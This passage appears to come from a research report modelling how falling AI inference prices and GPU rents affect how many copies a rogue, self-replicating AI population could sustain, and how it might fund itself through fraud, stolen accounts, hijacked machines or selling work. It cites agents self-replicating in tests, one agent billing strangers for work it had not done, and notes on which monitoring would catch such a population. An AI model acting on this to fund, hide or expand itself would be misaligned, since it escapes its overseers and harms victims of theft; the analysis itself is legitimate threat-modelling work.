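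Zhu also tracked the lowest price of models above two fixed levels of capability. It fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year for models above the median level of January 2025, and about 2.3 for models above the 75th percentile. The first figure is close to the 1.7 that Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest-scoring group. But both of Zhu's figures are prices per token. Zhu also tried to measure the cost per completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts all dated from the summer of 2026, and the sample included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's study, so Zhu could not test the estimate that costs fell by a factor of 13 a year.

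### Steps and leaked questions

Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, so a smooth exponential describes the timing poorly. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, contributed most to the February drop, and GPT-5 nano to the September one. In September, the index fell by about 21%, enough to raise K by 26%. A rogue population that could switch models would therefore grow in jumps when cheap new models came out, with little growth in between. Defenders might see no change for half a year and then face a much larger population.

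Zhu's work also points to a weakness that all these estimates share. If benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well without having the ability being tested. Zhu checked nine of the ten benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Six worked differently for models from different years. Leaks could explain this, but so could other causes. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated fall from 40% to 29% a year, with an interval that includes no fall.

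If a test's questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model's score would mislead anyone trying to predict the size of a rogue population. A cheap model might match an expensive one on the test but still fail at breaking into a server or deceiving a client. The price of reaching that score would then have fallen without any fall in the price of running a copy that can do those tasks.

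### Price cuts in late 2026

Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, but several large price cuts came just afterwards. On July 30, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, noted that GPT-5.6 Luna now cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Its input price had been $1. By late October, GPT-6 Luna cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Luna for input and less than half as much for output. If the newer model is at least as capable as the older one, the price of the older model's level of capability fell by more than half in three months.

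The AI newsletter Latent Space compared the July prices of GPT-5.6 Luna with those of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship model from March. At its highest reasoning setting, Luna matched GPT-5.4's score on Artificial Analysis's index. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15, so the price per token for that score had fallen about 13-fold in four months. Latent Space calculated that this was equivalent to a roughly 2,000-fold fall per year, but warned that developers train their models partly with such benchmarks in mind.

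Like Epoch AI's 900, the annual figure has little value as a forecast because it assumes that one exceptional drop will happen three times in a row. Even so, a population that needed GPT-5.4's level of ability could have run about 13 times as many copies by switching to Luna, if Luna used no more tokens and did the work equally well. An equal index score doesn't guarantee either condition, and Palisade's replication tests included GPT-5.4 but not Luna.

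### What the estimates imply for carrying capacity

The doubling times below assume a fixed budget and copies that can change models freely. For the two estimates based on token prices, they also assume that the number of tokens per task stays the same.

| Estimate | Measure | Times cheaper per year | Doubling time of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2021–2025 | Token price, cheapest model at each score | 9–900 | 1.2–3.8 months |
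| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Cost of a benchmark, cheapest models | 5–10 | 3.6–5.2 months |
| Roodman, 2023–2026 | Cost of reaching a score | 13 | 3.2 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two-year-old levels | Cost of reaching a score | 4.7 | 5.4 months |
| Zhu, 2025–2026 | Token price, average across the market | 1.7 | 16 months |

For a population that can switch models, a reasonable cautious estimate seems to be that the price falls about fivefold a year. The results for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, open-weight models and two-year-old capability levels are all between 4.6 and 5.3 times a year, although the SWE-bench figure is very uncertain. At a fivefold rate, the reference budget would support 5,000 copies a year later instead of 1,000. The true rate could be considerably higher for newly achieved abilities. It could also be lower, because nobody has measured the price of a fixed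 level of skill at earning money or evading shutdown.

### The rising cost of the best model

The best available model has become more expensive to use, even as any given level of ability has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holder on each of their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Each trend rests on only five to seven record-setting models, so the exact rates are uncertain. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

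The two trends are compatible because developers have used more computing as it has become cheaper, making the best models larger and having them reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the price of computing falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much computing, so the improved result costs ten times as much as the old one did.

A population that always moved to the best model would therefore shrink on a fixed budget. If the cost per copy followed the benchmark costs, a budget that ran 1,000 copies of this year's best model would run about 330 copies of next year's at the low end of the range of cost increases, and about 56 at the high end. If the population stayed at the same level of ability and costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10, the same budget could run 5,000 to 10,000 copies.

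How much capability a rogue AI population would lose by avoiding the most expensive models depends on the task. The best scores improved about twice as fast as cost-adjusted scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 12% to 14% faster on the mathematics and software benchmarks. A model that cost $0.10 to run on the mathematics benchmark scored about the same as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. On similar work, a population could spend a tenth as much per copy and stay only about three months behind.

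## How much of the fall reaches a population that keeps the same model?

A population that keeps the same model and buys tokens at list price gets very little of the fall in prices. Zhu found that posted prices for unchanged models fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the price of a constant level of capability fell by about 40%. Copies that run an open-weight model on rented machines can benefit more because the software for running models keeps improving, but rising rents cancelled part of that gain in 2026.

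### Two meanings of "no new models"

If AI developers stopped making more capable models, a rogue population's costs could still keep falling, depending on exactly what the developers had stopped doing.

On a strict reading of "no new models", copies keep the same weights. Their running cost can fall only if hardware gets cheaper, the software that runs the model gets more efficient, or the company selling access accepts less profit. On a loose reading, capability stays fixed, but developers still release smaller models that match the older, larger ones, and copies may switch to them.

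The fixed-capability prices in the previous section are all based on the loose reading. A population that kept running GPT-4 would have saved nothing when Microsoft released the far cheaper Phi 4.

Some rogue populations might be tied to one set of weights. A copy with its own goal would have a reason not to spend its budget on a different model, which might not share that goal. A population built on stolen weights has only the stolen version. A copy that replicates by copying its own files, as the Qwen models did in Palisade's tests, produces the same weights by default. But a population that cares only about income could switch whenever a cheaper model came out.

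### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score into shrinking profit margins, better hardware, and algorithmic progress, which here means every technical gain other than better chips. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the GPUs. If prices fall faster across all models than across open-weight ones, the difference probably comes from shrinking margins. To estimate algorithmic progress, they divide the yearly rate at which open-weight prices fall by the yearly improvement in hardware.

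| Times cheaper per year | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Narrower margins | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The three factors multiply to give the total fall in price. On a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about 70% of the fall on the science benchmark and about half on the mathematics benchmark.

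The hardware figure is probably a little too high. It comes from an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30% fall in cost, which is a factor of 1.43. Using 1.3 instead gives factors of about 3.5 and 3.6 for algorithmic progress.

That correction is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The 90% interval for algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.54 to 6.75. The margin figure for the same benchmark is even less certain, because the rates for all models and for open-weight models are so close that margins may not have shrunk at all.

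The factor of 3 also describes only the best choices available to a buyer. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have delivered. To support the factor of 3, Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of energy efficiency that measured a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant. But that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so the annual gain was only about 1.8-fold. Tadepalli (2026), who needed a rate of efficiency progress for a model of AI research, found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

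### Which gains need new weights

The cost of running a model depends mostly on how many parameters it uses for each token, called its active parameters, because arithmetic and memory traffic both grow with that number. In a LessWrong post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues therefore separate techniques that reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given quality from techniques that reduce the cost per parameter. Reducing active parameters nearly always means training a new model, but many techniques that reduce the cost per parameter work on an existing one.

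| Technique | How it saves money | Works on an existing model? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Trains a small model to imitate a large one | No |
| Overtraining | Trains a small model on far more text than its size would normally justify | No |
| Mixture of experts | Builds the model in sections and uses only a few of them for each token | No |
| Batching | Reads the parameters from memory once for many sessions | Yes |
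| Caching | Stores the results of processing earlier text | Yes |
| Speculative decoding | Has a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass | Yes |
| Quantization | Stores each parameter in fewer bits | Yes, with some rounding |

Quantization is a borderline case because rounding the parameters changes them slightly. But it requires no new training, so it fits the strict reading better than the loose one. It can make a model much smaller. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up about 3,200 gigabytes instead of 800.

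The LessWrong post also gives some evidence of how much of the progress needs new weights. Its prices all date from mid-2025, so old and new models were both running on current hardware and, at least in principle, with current software. The comparison therefore excludes any improvement that cut the cost of running old and new models equally. Newer open-weight models were still far cheaper than older ones of the same quality. Among the cheapest models in each quality band, the price fell by a factor of 7 to 28 per year of release date. A regression on a wider set of models gave a factor of about 3 to 4.

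Most algorithmic progress therefore seems to come in new weights, which the population can't adopt on the strict reading. The evidence is indirect, because companies that host models may not have bothered to tune their software for old ones.

Narrower profit margins could help either kind of population for a while. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that competition can only lower prices to the competitive level, so these savings eventually run out.

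### The same model on the same chip

The cleanest test of the strict reading is to run one model on one type of chip and see how its speed changes as the software improves. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, allows this comparison because chipmakers resubmit results for the same models every few months. The April 2026 round included large gains for Nvidia. *NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records* lists these speeds, in tokens per second per GPU:

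| Model and test | Previous round | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

The two rounds were about six months apart. AI Beat (2026) attributes the 2.77-fold gain entirely to software, although it reports the figure for a different MLPerf test, one for interactive use. One of the four techniques it credits is running the two stages of a request, reading the input and writing the output, on separate GPUs. Reading needs a lot of arithmetic, while writing mostly needs fast access to memory, so an operator who runs both on the same GPUs has to compromise.

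The server test sends requests over time and limits how long each may take, while the offline test supplies all the work at once with no deadline. A rogue population that could wait for its answers would be closer to the offline case, where the gains were smaller but the starting speed was higher.

The gains also seem to be largest soon after a model comes out. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a public benchmark that the company reruns as software improves. For DeepSeek V4, SemiAnalysis advertised a 100-fold improvement in the 26 days after release. Engineers had hardly begun adapting their software to the model at release, so most of that gain probably came from this initial work. NVIDIA reported a milder version of the same pattern for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, whose speed on a B200 was "substantially lower" at launch than a few months later.

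An older model has less room for improvement. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, gained 21% to 52% in those six months, and even that rate is unlikely to last. A population that stayed with one model for years would probably get most of its software savings early.

Better chips are the other source of savings for an unchanged model. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes hardware gains as yearly jumps and software gains as continuous. The jumps can be much larger than the average rate of 1.3 a year. When each user receives 75 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's GB200 system delivered up to 55 times the performance of the H100. This is an extreme case because the H100 is poorly suited to that speed. Still, a population that was able to rent a GB200 and moved the same weights to it from H100s could save a great deal, even at several times the hourly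 rent.

### Posted prices for unchanged models

A population that buys tokens gets these savings only if the seller lowers the price. Zhu measured sellers' price changes with a matched-model index. For every listing with a price in two consecutive months, the index takes the ratio of the new price to the old one. It then averages the ratios and links the monthly averages into a chain. A new model enters only in its second month, so the index excludes the saving from switching to it and directly measures the price change for a population that keeps the same model.

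The matched-model index fell by 0.07 log points a year, against 0.51 for the quality-adjusted index. A buyer who never switched models would therefore have missed about 86% of the fall, with a 95% interval of 37% to 97%. In the three months when the quality-adjusted index dropped most, models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the fall. Between January and July 2026, the matched-model index moved by only 0.003.

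Zhu's first version, from August 2026, included that month's data and so reported a faster fall on both measures, at 0.10 and 0.73 log points a year. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new, so much of the movement came from the switch to a different data source. The revised figures are more trustworthy because they stop in July. In both versions, unchanged models account for only about 14% of the fall.

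How fast prices fall for unchanged models depends on the period and the models included. Starting in 2024 instead of 2025 roughly doubles the rate, to about 0.15 log points a year. Among the 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, prices of unchanged models rose by 0.24 log points in 2025. At that rate, a population that kept running one of those models on a fixed budget would have shrunk by about a fifth in a year.

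Prices can rise when hosts drop old models. Gundlach and colleagues found several price increases in their data and generally attributed them to cheap platforms withdrawing support, which left only more expensive sellers. They found only one case of a developer changing the price of an existing proprietary model.

The posted price of an unchanged model probably falls less than the cost of running it, because developers often pass on their savings in the price of the next model. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited better inference and caching for GPT-6 Luna's lower price. Some of those improvements might also have made the old model cheaper to run. A population running its own open-weight model would get such savings as soon as it updated its software.

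### The 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna

Developers usually leave old prices alone, but there were two large exceptions in the second half of 2026. The table shows the estimated effect on an agent's bill, based on the price changes that Woolf collected and TraceLab's mix of tokens. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Date | Change | Same weights? | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Agent's bill |
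|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Cut to GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 1.00 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 6.00 → 1.20 | −80% |
| August 21 | Three-month cut to GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 5 → 4 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 30 → 20 | −22% |
| September 1 | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | No | 10 → 10 | 1.00 → 0.25 | 50 → 50 | −46% |
| September 22 | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | No | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 1.20 → 0.50 | −51% |
| September 22 | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | No | 4 → 2 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 20 → 10 | −50% |
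| September 22 | Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | No | 5 → 4 | 0.50 → 0.20 | 25 → 20 | −45% |

A population running on Luna could have kept five times as many copies on July 30 as on July 29, with the same weights and budget. At Zhu's rate for unchanged models, that increase would have taken about 23 years. The price cut came too late to have much effect on Zhu's index, which ends in July. Even an earlier cut would have lowered the index by only about 0.005 log points, assuming that Luna was one of about 295 equally weighted listings.

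OpenAI said in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the price cut passed on savings from better models, better serving software and better management of agents' context. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that rewriting the low-level GPU code cut serving costs by 20%, and that a better drafting model for speculative decoding raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Neither change alters the main model's weights, so both are good examples of savings on the strict reading.

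These savings are too small to explain the cut. Together they would lower costs by about 30%, enough to take Luna's input price from $1.00 to $0.70. Getting to $0.20 would require another 3.5-fold saving. OpenAI said that distributing work better across its machines had "dramatically" reduced costs and that tuning the system to different workloads had brought further gains, but it gave no figures for either.

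The prices of the other models in the family also suggest that margins mattered. On the day OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, it cut the price of the mid-sized model, Terra, by 20% and left the price of the largest, Sol, unchanged. Yet the kernel savings that OpenAI quantified came from work on serving Sol. Efficiency could explain such different cuts only if Luna had gained far more than the larger models, which OpenAI did not claim. OpenAI did offer Sol customers faster output, so some of the savings may have gone into speed rather than lower prices.

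Competition fits the pattern better. DeepSeek had released its V4 Flash model in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, well below Luna's original price. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentioned pressure from cheap Chinese models and noted that the cut came only three weeks after launch, when most cuts take months. Luna's original price was therefore probably too high. Most of the 80% cut looks like it came out of OpenAI's margin, although OpenAI has not published the costs that would settle the question.

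The reason a price fell affects how long the savings last and who gets them. Better serving software can spread to open-weight models, and a rogue population could use it on its own machines. If a company instead cuts its margin, only copies that buy from that company benefit, and the margin can fall only so far. The company can also raise the price again, as the three-month limit on the Sol discount implied.

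### GPU rents rose in 2026

The decomposition assumes that hardware gets steadily cheaper, but GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), an Axios article using data from the firms Silicon Data and Ramp.

The size of the increase varies with the chip, the type of contract and the index. Short-term rents for the B200 rose 28% between May and November, while rents on one-year contracts rose 22% and on two-year contracts 14%, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item from December 4. Rents for the H100 and A100 rose less. A rogue population would probably have to rent short-term, since a long contract invites more scrutiny, so it would face the largest increase. At a fixed budget and constant speed, a 28% higher rent means 22% fewer copies.

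Rents for older chips jumped too, but less steadily. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on September 7, up 22% in a month. Over those 30 days the price moved between about $2.50 and more than $3. The $2.74 that EconoTimes reported for mid-October comes from a different index, so it does not prove that rents had dropped again.

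Until late 2025, most observers expected H100 and H200 rents to drop sharply as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, became available. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips rented H100s instead, which pushed up the rental price of a four-year-old chip.

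Falling token prices are part of the explanation, because people use more tokens when they get cheaper, and serving them takes more GPUs. At Vercel, which routes requests to many AI models, the average cost per token fell to 43% of its April level by October. Total spending still rose, as Woolf notes, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Manufacturers can't expand the supply of chips that quickly, so the extra demand raises rents. This resembles the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the 19th century that using coal more efficiently would increase the amount burned.

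Phillips adds that spending on AI has recently slowed sharply because of the price cuts, even as usage has surged. By that account, AI companies charge less than the service costs them, and the gap is widening. If so, investors are subsidizing a rogue population that buys tokens, but not one that rents GPUs, and token prices could rise when those investors lose patience.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave rental prices for the newest chips at the end of November: $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. The earlier server calculations used much lower figures, SemiAnalysis's retail rents of $2.60 and $4.25. Rising prices can't explain the whole gap, because Silicon Data found an increase of only 28% in six months. The sources must be measuring different kinds of rental.

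If a rogue population had to pay the November rates, an eight-GPU B300 server would cost about $2,080 a day instead of $816. The reference budget of $10,000 a day would rent four of them instead of twelve and run about 1,500 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of 4,600. The minimum viable size would rise from 82 copies to 209 if each copy could pay $10 a day toward a server's rent.

### What 1,000 copies become after a year

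The table shows how large a population that starts with 1,000 copies would become at each rate, if its budget and token use per copy stay the same.

| Rate of price decline | What it measures | Copies after one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 log points a year | Posted prices of unchanged models | 1,073 | 9.9 years |
| 0.10 log points a year | The same, including August 2026 | 1,105 | 6.9 years |
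| 1.3 times a year | Long-run hardware trend | 1,300 | 2.6 years |
| 0.51 log points a year | Quality-adjusted prices across the market | 1,665 | 16 months |
| 0.73 log points a year | The same, including August 2026 | 2,075 | 11 months |
| 3 times a year | Algorithmic progress alone | 3,000 | 7.6 months |
| 10 times a year | Fixed capability, top of Gundlach and colleagues' range | 10,000 | 3.6 months |

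The first three rows fit the strict reading. The two quality-adjusted rows and the last row fit the loose reading. Algorithmic progress partly fits each reading, but most of it seems to need new weights.

No single row describes a population that runs its own open-weight model on rented GPUs, because it gains from better software but loses from higher rents. Combining the MLPerf gains with the 28% rise in B200 rents gives a rough range, although the two cover different six-month periods. With Llama 3.1 405B's 21% offline gain, 1,000 copies would become about 945 after six months. With DeepSeek-R1's 177% server gain, they would become about 2,160.

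## Does a rogue population's income hold up when tokens get cheaper?

Stolen money keeps its value when tokens get cheaper, but income from selling AI work probably does not. The number of copies is the budget divided by the running cost per copy (K = B / c), so halving the cost doubles the number of copies only if the budget stays the same. A population that lives on theft can expect a roughly stable budget, but one that sells its work competes with legitimate AI services whose costs have also fallen, so its customers will expect to pay less. Selling work may not earn much in the first place, since agents left to run a business in 2026 tests with real money have so far earned almost nothing.

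### How income responds to price

Economists describe how strongly one quantity responds to another with an elasticity. Suppose the budget follows the running cost according to

B = B₀ × (c / c₀)^e

where B₀ and c₀ are the starting values and e is the income elasticity. For small changes, a 1% fall in running cost lowers income by e%. Dividing both sides by c gives the carrying capacity:

K = K₀ × (c / c₀)^(e − 1)

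The table applies this to the reference example of $10,000 a day and 1,000 copies costing $10 each.

| Income elasticity | Daily budget after prices halve | Copies after prices halve | Copies after a fivefold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | $10,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| e = 0.5 | $7,071 | 1,414 | 2,236 |
| e = 1 | $5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For a population that can switch models, a cautious estimate is that token prices fall fivefold in a year. The doubling time of K becomes ln 2 / ((1 − e) × g), so K never doubles if e = 1. With a fivefold annual fall, K doubles in 5.2 months if e = 0 and in 10.3 months if e = 0.5.

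The elasticity can also fall outside this range. If it is above 1, income drops faster than costs and the population shrinks. If it is negative, income rises as tokens get cheaper, for instance because a fraud that was unprofitable becomes profitable.

A population with several sources of income would not have a constant elasticity. Suppose half its income is fixed in dollars and half follows the price of computing. Its elasticity starts at 0.5, but after a fivefold fall in prices it has $6,000 a day and can run 3,000 copies, compared with the 2,236 in the table for a constant elasticity of 0.5. The fixed income now makes up five-sixths of the total, so the elasticity has dropped to about 0.17.

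### Stolen money

The amount in a victim's bank account doesn't depend on the price of tokens, so e is close to 0 for theft and fraud. *ClawCoin* (2026) treats the changing amount of work that a dollar buys as a defect, and proposes a currency for AI agents that would buy a stable amount of computing. A rogue population would do better with dollars as long as computing keeps getting cheaper, because the coin's dollar value would fall as fast as the copies' running costs.

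Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), and AARP puts the increase over 2024 at 26%. IC3 lists investment fraud as the costliest type at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise at $3 billion. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.

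The FBI also counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of that, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which adds that the FBI thinks the totals may be too low. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, enough to run one copy at $10 a day for almost 11 years. A population that took in 1% of the $893 million would have about $24,500 a day, enough to run about 2,450 copies.

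These figures measure victims' losses, and a complaint counts as AI-related if AI played any part, such as a faked voice. They don't show how much an agent could steal without a human criminal to launder the proceeds, but they make it unlikely that a shortage of money to steal would limit a small population.

Theft by hacking is easier to measure, because researchers can simulate it. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study for Anthropic on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency on a blockchain. They ran GPT-5 once against each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, on a simulated copy of the blockchain, and it found two it could steal from.

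| | Per attempt | Per successful theft |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.30 | $1,847 |
| Cost of tokens | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $0.08 | $109 |

With a margin that thin, the token price matters a great deal. If tokens had cost half as much, the profit per attempt would have been $0.69, about nine times as high, because the contracts would still have held the same amount of money. But two successes are too few to establish an average, and other people found both flaws at around the same time. A real attacker exploited one of them four days after the agent found it.

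Xiao and colleagues expected the cost to keep falling. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful theft fell by 70%, so the same spending bought about 3.4 times as many thefts. That saving came from new models, so a population that kept its old model would have missed it. Models have since improved, and Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview beat every other model it tested on an updated version of the benchmark.

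### Stolen accounts

A population can also steal access to AI models directly, by using someone else's account with a provider. The account's value depends on which limit the population reaches first. If it is a monthly spending limit of $1,000, the account pays for 100 copy-days at $10 each, or 200 once prices halve, so e = 0. But providers also limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. A population that reaches that limit first gains nothing from a price cut, so e = 1.

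The distinction between spending and usage also applies to detection. If a customer relies on noticing an unexpected bill, lower prices let more copies run before the bill looks strange. Monitoring software that flags unusual request volume triggers at the same number of copies regardless of price.

There seems to be no official total for losses from stolen AI accounts. IC3's ten costliest types of crime don't include this kind of theft, and a victim might report it as a data breach or just ask the provider for a refund. A population of 1,000 copies that costs $10,000 a day to run would need 300 stolen accounts every month if each were limited to $1,000 a month. If prices halved, it would need 150.

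### Hijacked machines

Copies running on other people's hardware pay no rent, much like cryptojackers, who mine cryptocurrency on computers they have broken into. What they have stolen is a fixed amount of computing. Its market value falls along with the price of computing, so e = 1 and a price cut leaves K where it was. It is simpler to leave prices out:

K = number of machines × copies per machine

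Neither the 28% rise in B200 rents in 2026 nor a price cut by OpenAI would have changed the number of copies in such a population. Each machine can run more copies only if the software that runs the model gets more efficient or the copies switch to a smaller model.

In one of the six tasks in *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an agent has 12 hours to build software that serves a 320-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia GB300 GPUs. The benchmark then replays recorded sessions of real coding agents and calculates how much each GPU would earn per hour at fixed token prices. Better software raised this from $8.18 to $11.52 on identical GPUs. Because prices were fixed, the whole 41% increase came from doing more work on the same hardware, and a population with hijacked machines could use that extra capacity to run roughly 41% more copies.

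A population with a strong enough model might be able to make the improvement itself instead of waiting for someone to publish it. On all six tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the software that human engineers had built. But a hijacked machine is unlikely to be a GB300. An eight-GPU H200 server runs 11 copies, so 1,000 copies would need about 90 servers, and each would have to stay hijacked without its owner noticing the load.

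### Selling work

Honest work might be the most worrying way for a rogue population to support itself, since there would be no victim to complain. Income from honest work is also the most likely to shrink as tokens get cheaper.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. As computing becomes more plentiful in the model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do the same work, which is what that computing could earn in its next best use. Competition sets this limit, because a client who can have a machine do a job for $1 has no reason to pay a worker much more. The worker in the model is human, but the same limit applies to a rogue copy competing with legitimate ones.

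Suppose a job takes 2 million tokens. At $0.50 per million, a legitimate AI service spends $1 on it and charges $1.20. A rogue copy that does ten such jobs a day at that price earns $12 and spends $10. If the price of tokens halves, the legitimate service can charge $0.60 and keep the same percentage margin. The rogue copy has to match that price, so it now earns $6 a day and spends $5. Its income still covers its token costs, so the work that supported 1,000 copies before the cut can still support 1,000 copies.

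Restrepo's result describes the long run. In their response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) describe it as a prediction about a world with artificial general intelligence and abundant computing. In 2026 many clients would still compare a copy's price with a human freelancer's, which depends little on token prices, so e could start near 0. It would move toward 1 as more AI services entered the same line of work.

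Other economists have found reasons why prices might stay above the cost of computing, though neither would help a rogue population much. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) observes that perception and movement often take far more computing than mathematics or logic. Physical work could therefore remain with humans for a long time, but software copies can't do it, so they would be selling the kind of work that takes the least computing to reproduce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having humans check AI work. A seller that clients trust could charge extra for saving them the trouble, but an anonymous seller with a false identity would more likely have to offer a discount.

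Lower prices could also attract more work, as they did at Vercel, where total spending rose even as tokens got cheaper. For the AI market as a whole, this is a negative elasticity of spending with respect to price. A rogue population could share in the growth only if it found the new customers and passed their identity checks.

The open market for services that agents sell is still tiny. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* counted 96,056 services with measured use in the 30 days to December 2, 2026. At list prices, all their calls were worth $74,931, or about 78 cents per service. A rogue population that took the entire market would earn about $2,500 a day, enough to run 250 copies at $10 a day each. Its income could be lower still, because list prices can be higher than what buyers paid.

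#### Selling work with an old model

The formula assumes that the population's own costs fall as fast as everyone else's. If the population kept the same weights, its token price would fall by only about 7% a year, while its competitors' costs would fall about fivefold as they switched to cheaper models. Cheaper AI would then shrink the population instead of enlarging it. After a year, a population of 1,000 would be down to about 215 copies with e = 1, or about 480 with e = 0.5.

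A population that wanted to keep its original goals might therefore have to either change models or give up honest work. If it stole dollars instead, it could keep its old model and still grow by about 7% a year.

### What agents earn when the money is real

In April 2026, *Self-Sovereign Agent* noted a lack of benchmarks that measure both an agent's revenue and its costs. The paper's best example of an agent earning money published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. The paper also cited a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $24 a day. An agent with that revenue and that running cost would have made a profit of only about $5 a day. Several groups have since tested agents with real bank accounts.

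Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is the largest of these tests. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that the agents had payment processing, web hosting and email, and 77 hours to make a profit without human help. All 15 businesses lost money. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, lists 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude for a total of $698. Astra sold nothing but still came first because it lost only $89 per business, while Claude lost $203. Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, and Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

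Claude's businesses brought in an average of about $44 a day each. That would cover the $10 running cost in the reference example, but they spent about $107 a day each to earn it. The worst performer, a service for printing funeral programs, made two sales and lost $503.

A rogue population could ignore the rules of that test, which banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they sent 2,797 spam emails, and one, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. They earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on tokens and $360 on other things. The experimenters voided the invoices immediately, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would have paid them. But it suggests that ordinary spam isn't an easy way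 for an agent to find customers.

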